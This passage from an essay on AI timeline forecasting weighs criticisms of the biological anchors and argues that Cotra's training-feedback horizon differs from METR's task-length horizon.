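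The criticism is fair when applied to the evolution anchor. No experiment has shown what weight the anchor should have, so Hobbhahn's cut from 10 per cent to 3 was a judgement, as is any cut to zero. The criticism is less fair when applied to the growth rates, because Crox could show with data that Cotra's were wrong.

Some forecasters now use task lengths to choose among the neural-network anchors. Astral Codex Ten treats the seconds-based anchor as refuted, because systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and argues that AI able to take over much of AI research will need to handle projects of a few weeks to a few months. This mixes Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before feedback during training, with METR's, which is the length of the tasks a finished system completes. A system trained mostly on short examples might still manage long tasks, so a long METR horizon doesn't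 prove that training required feedback on long tasks.
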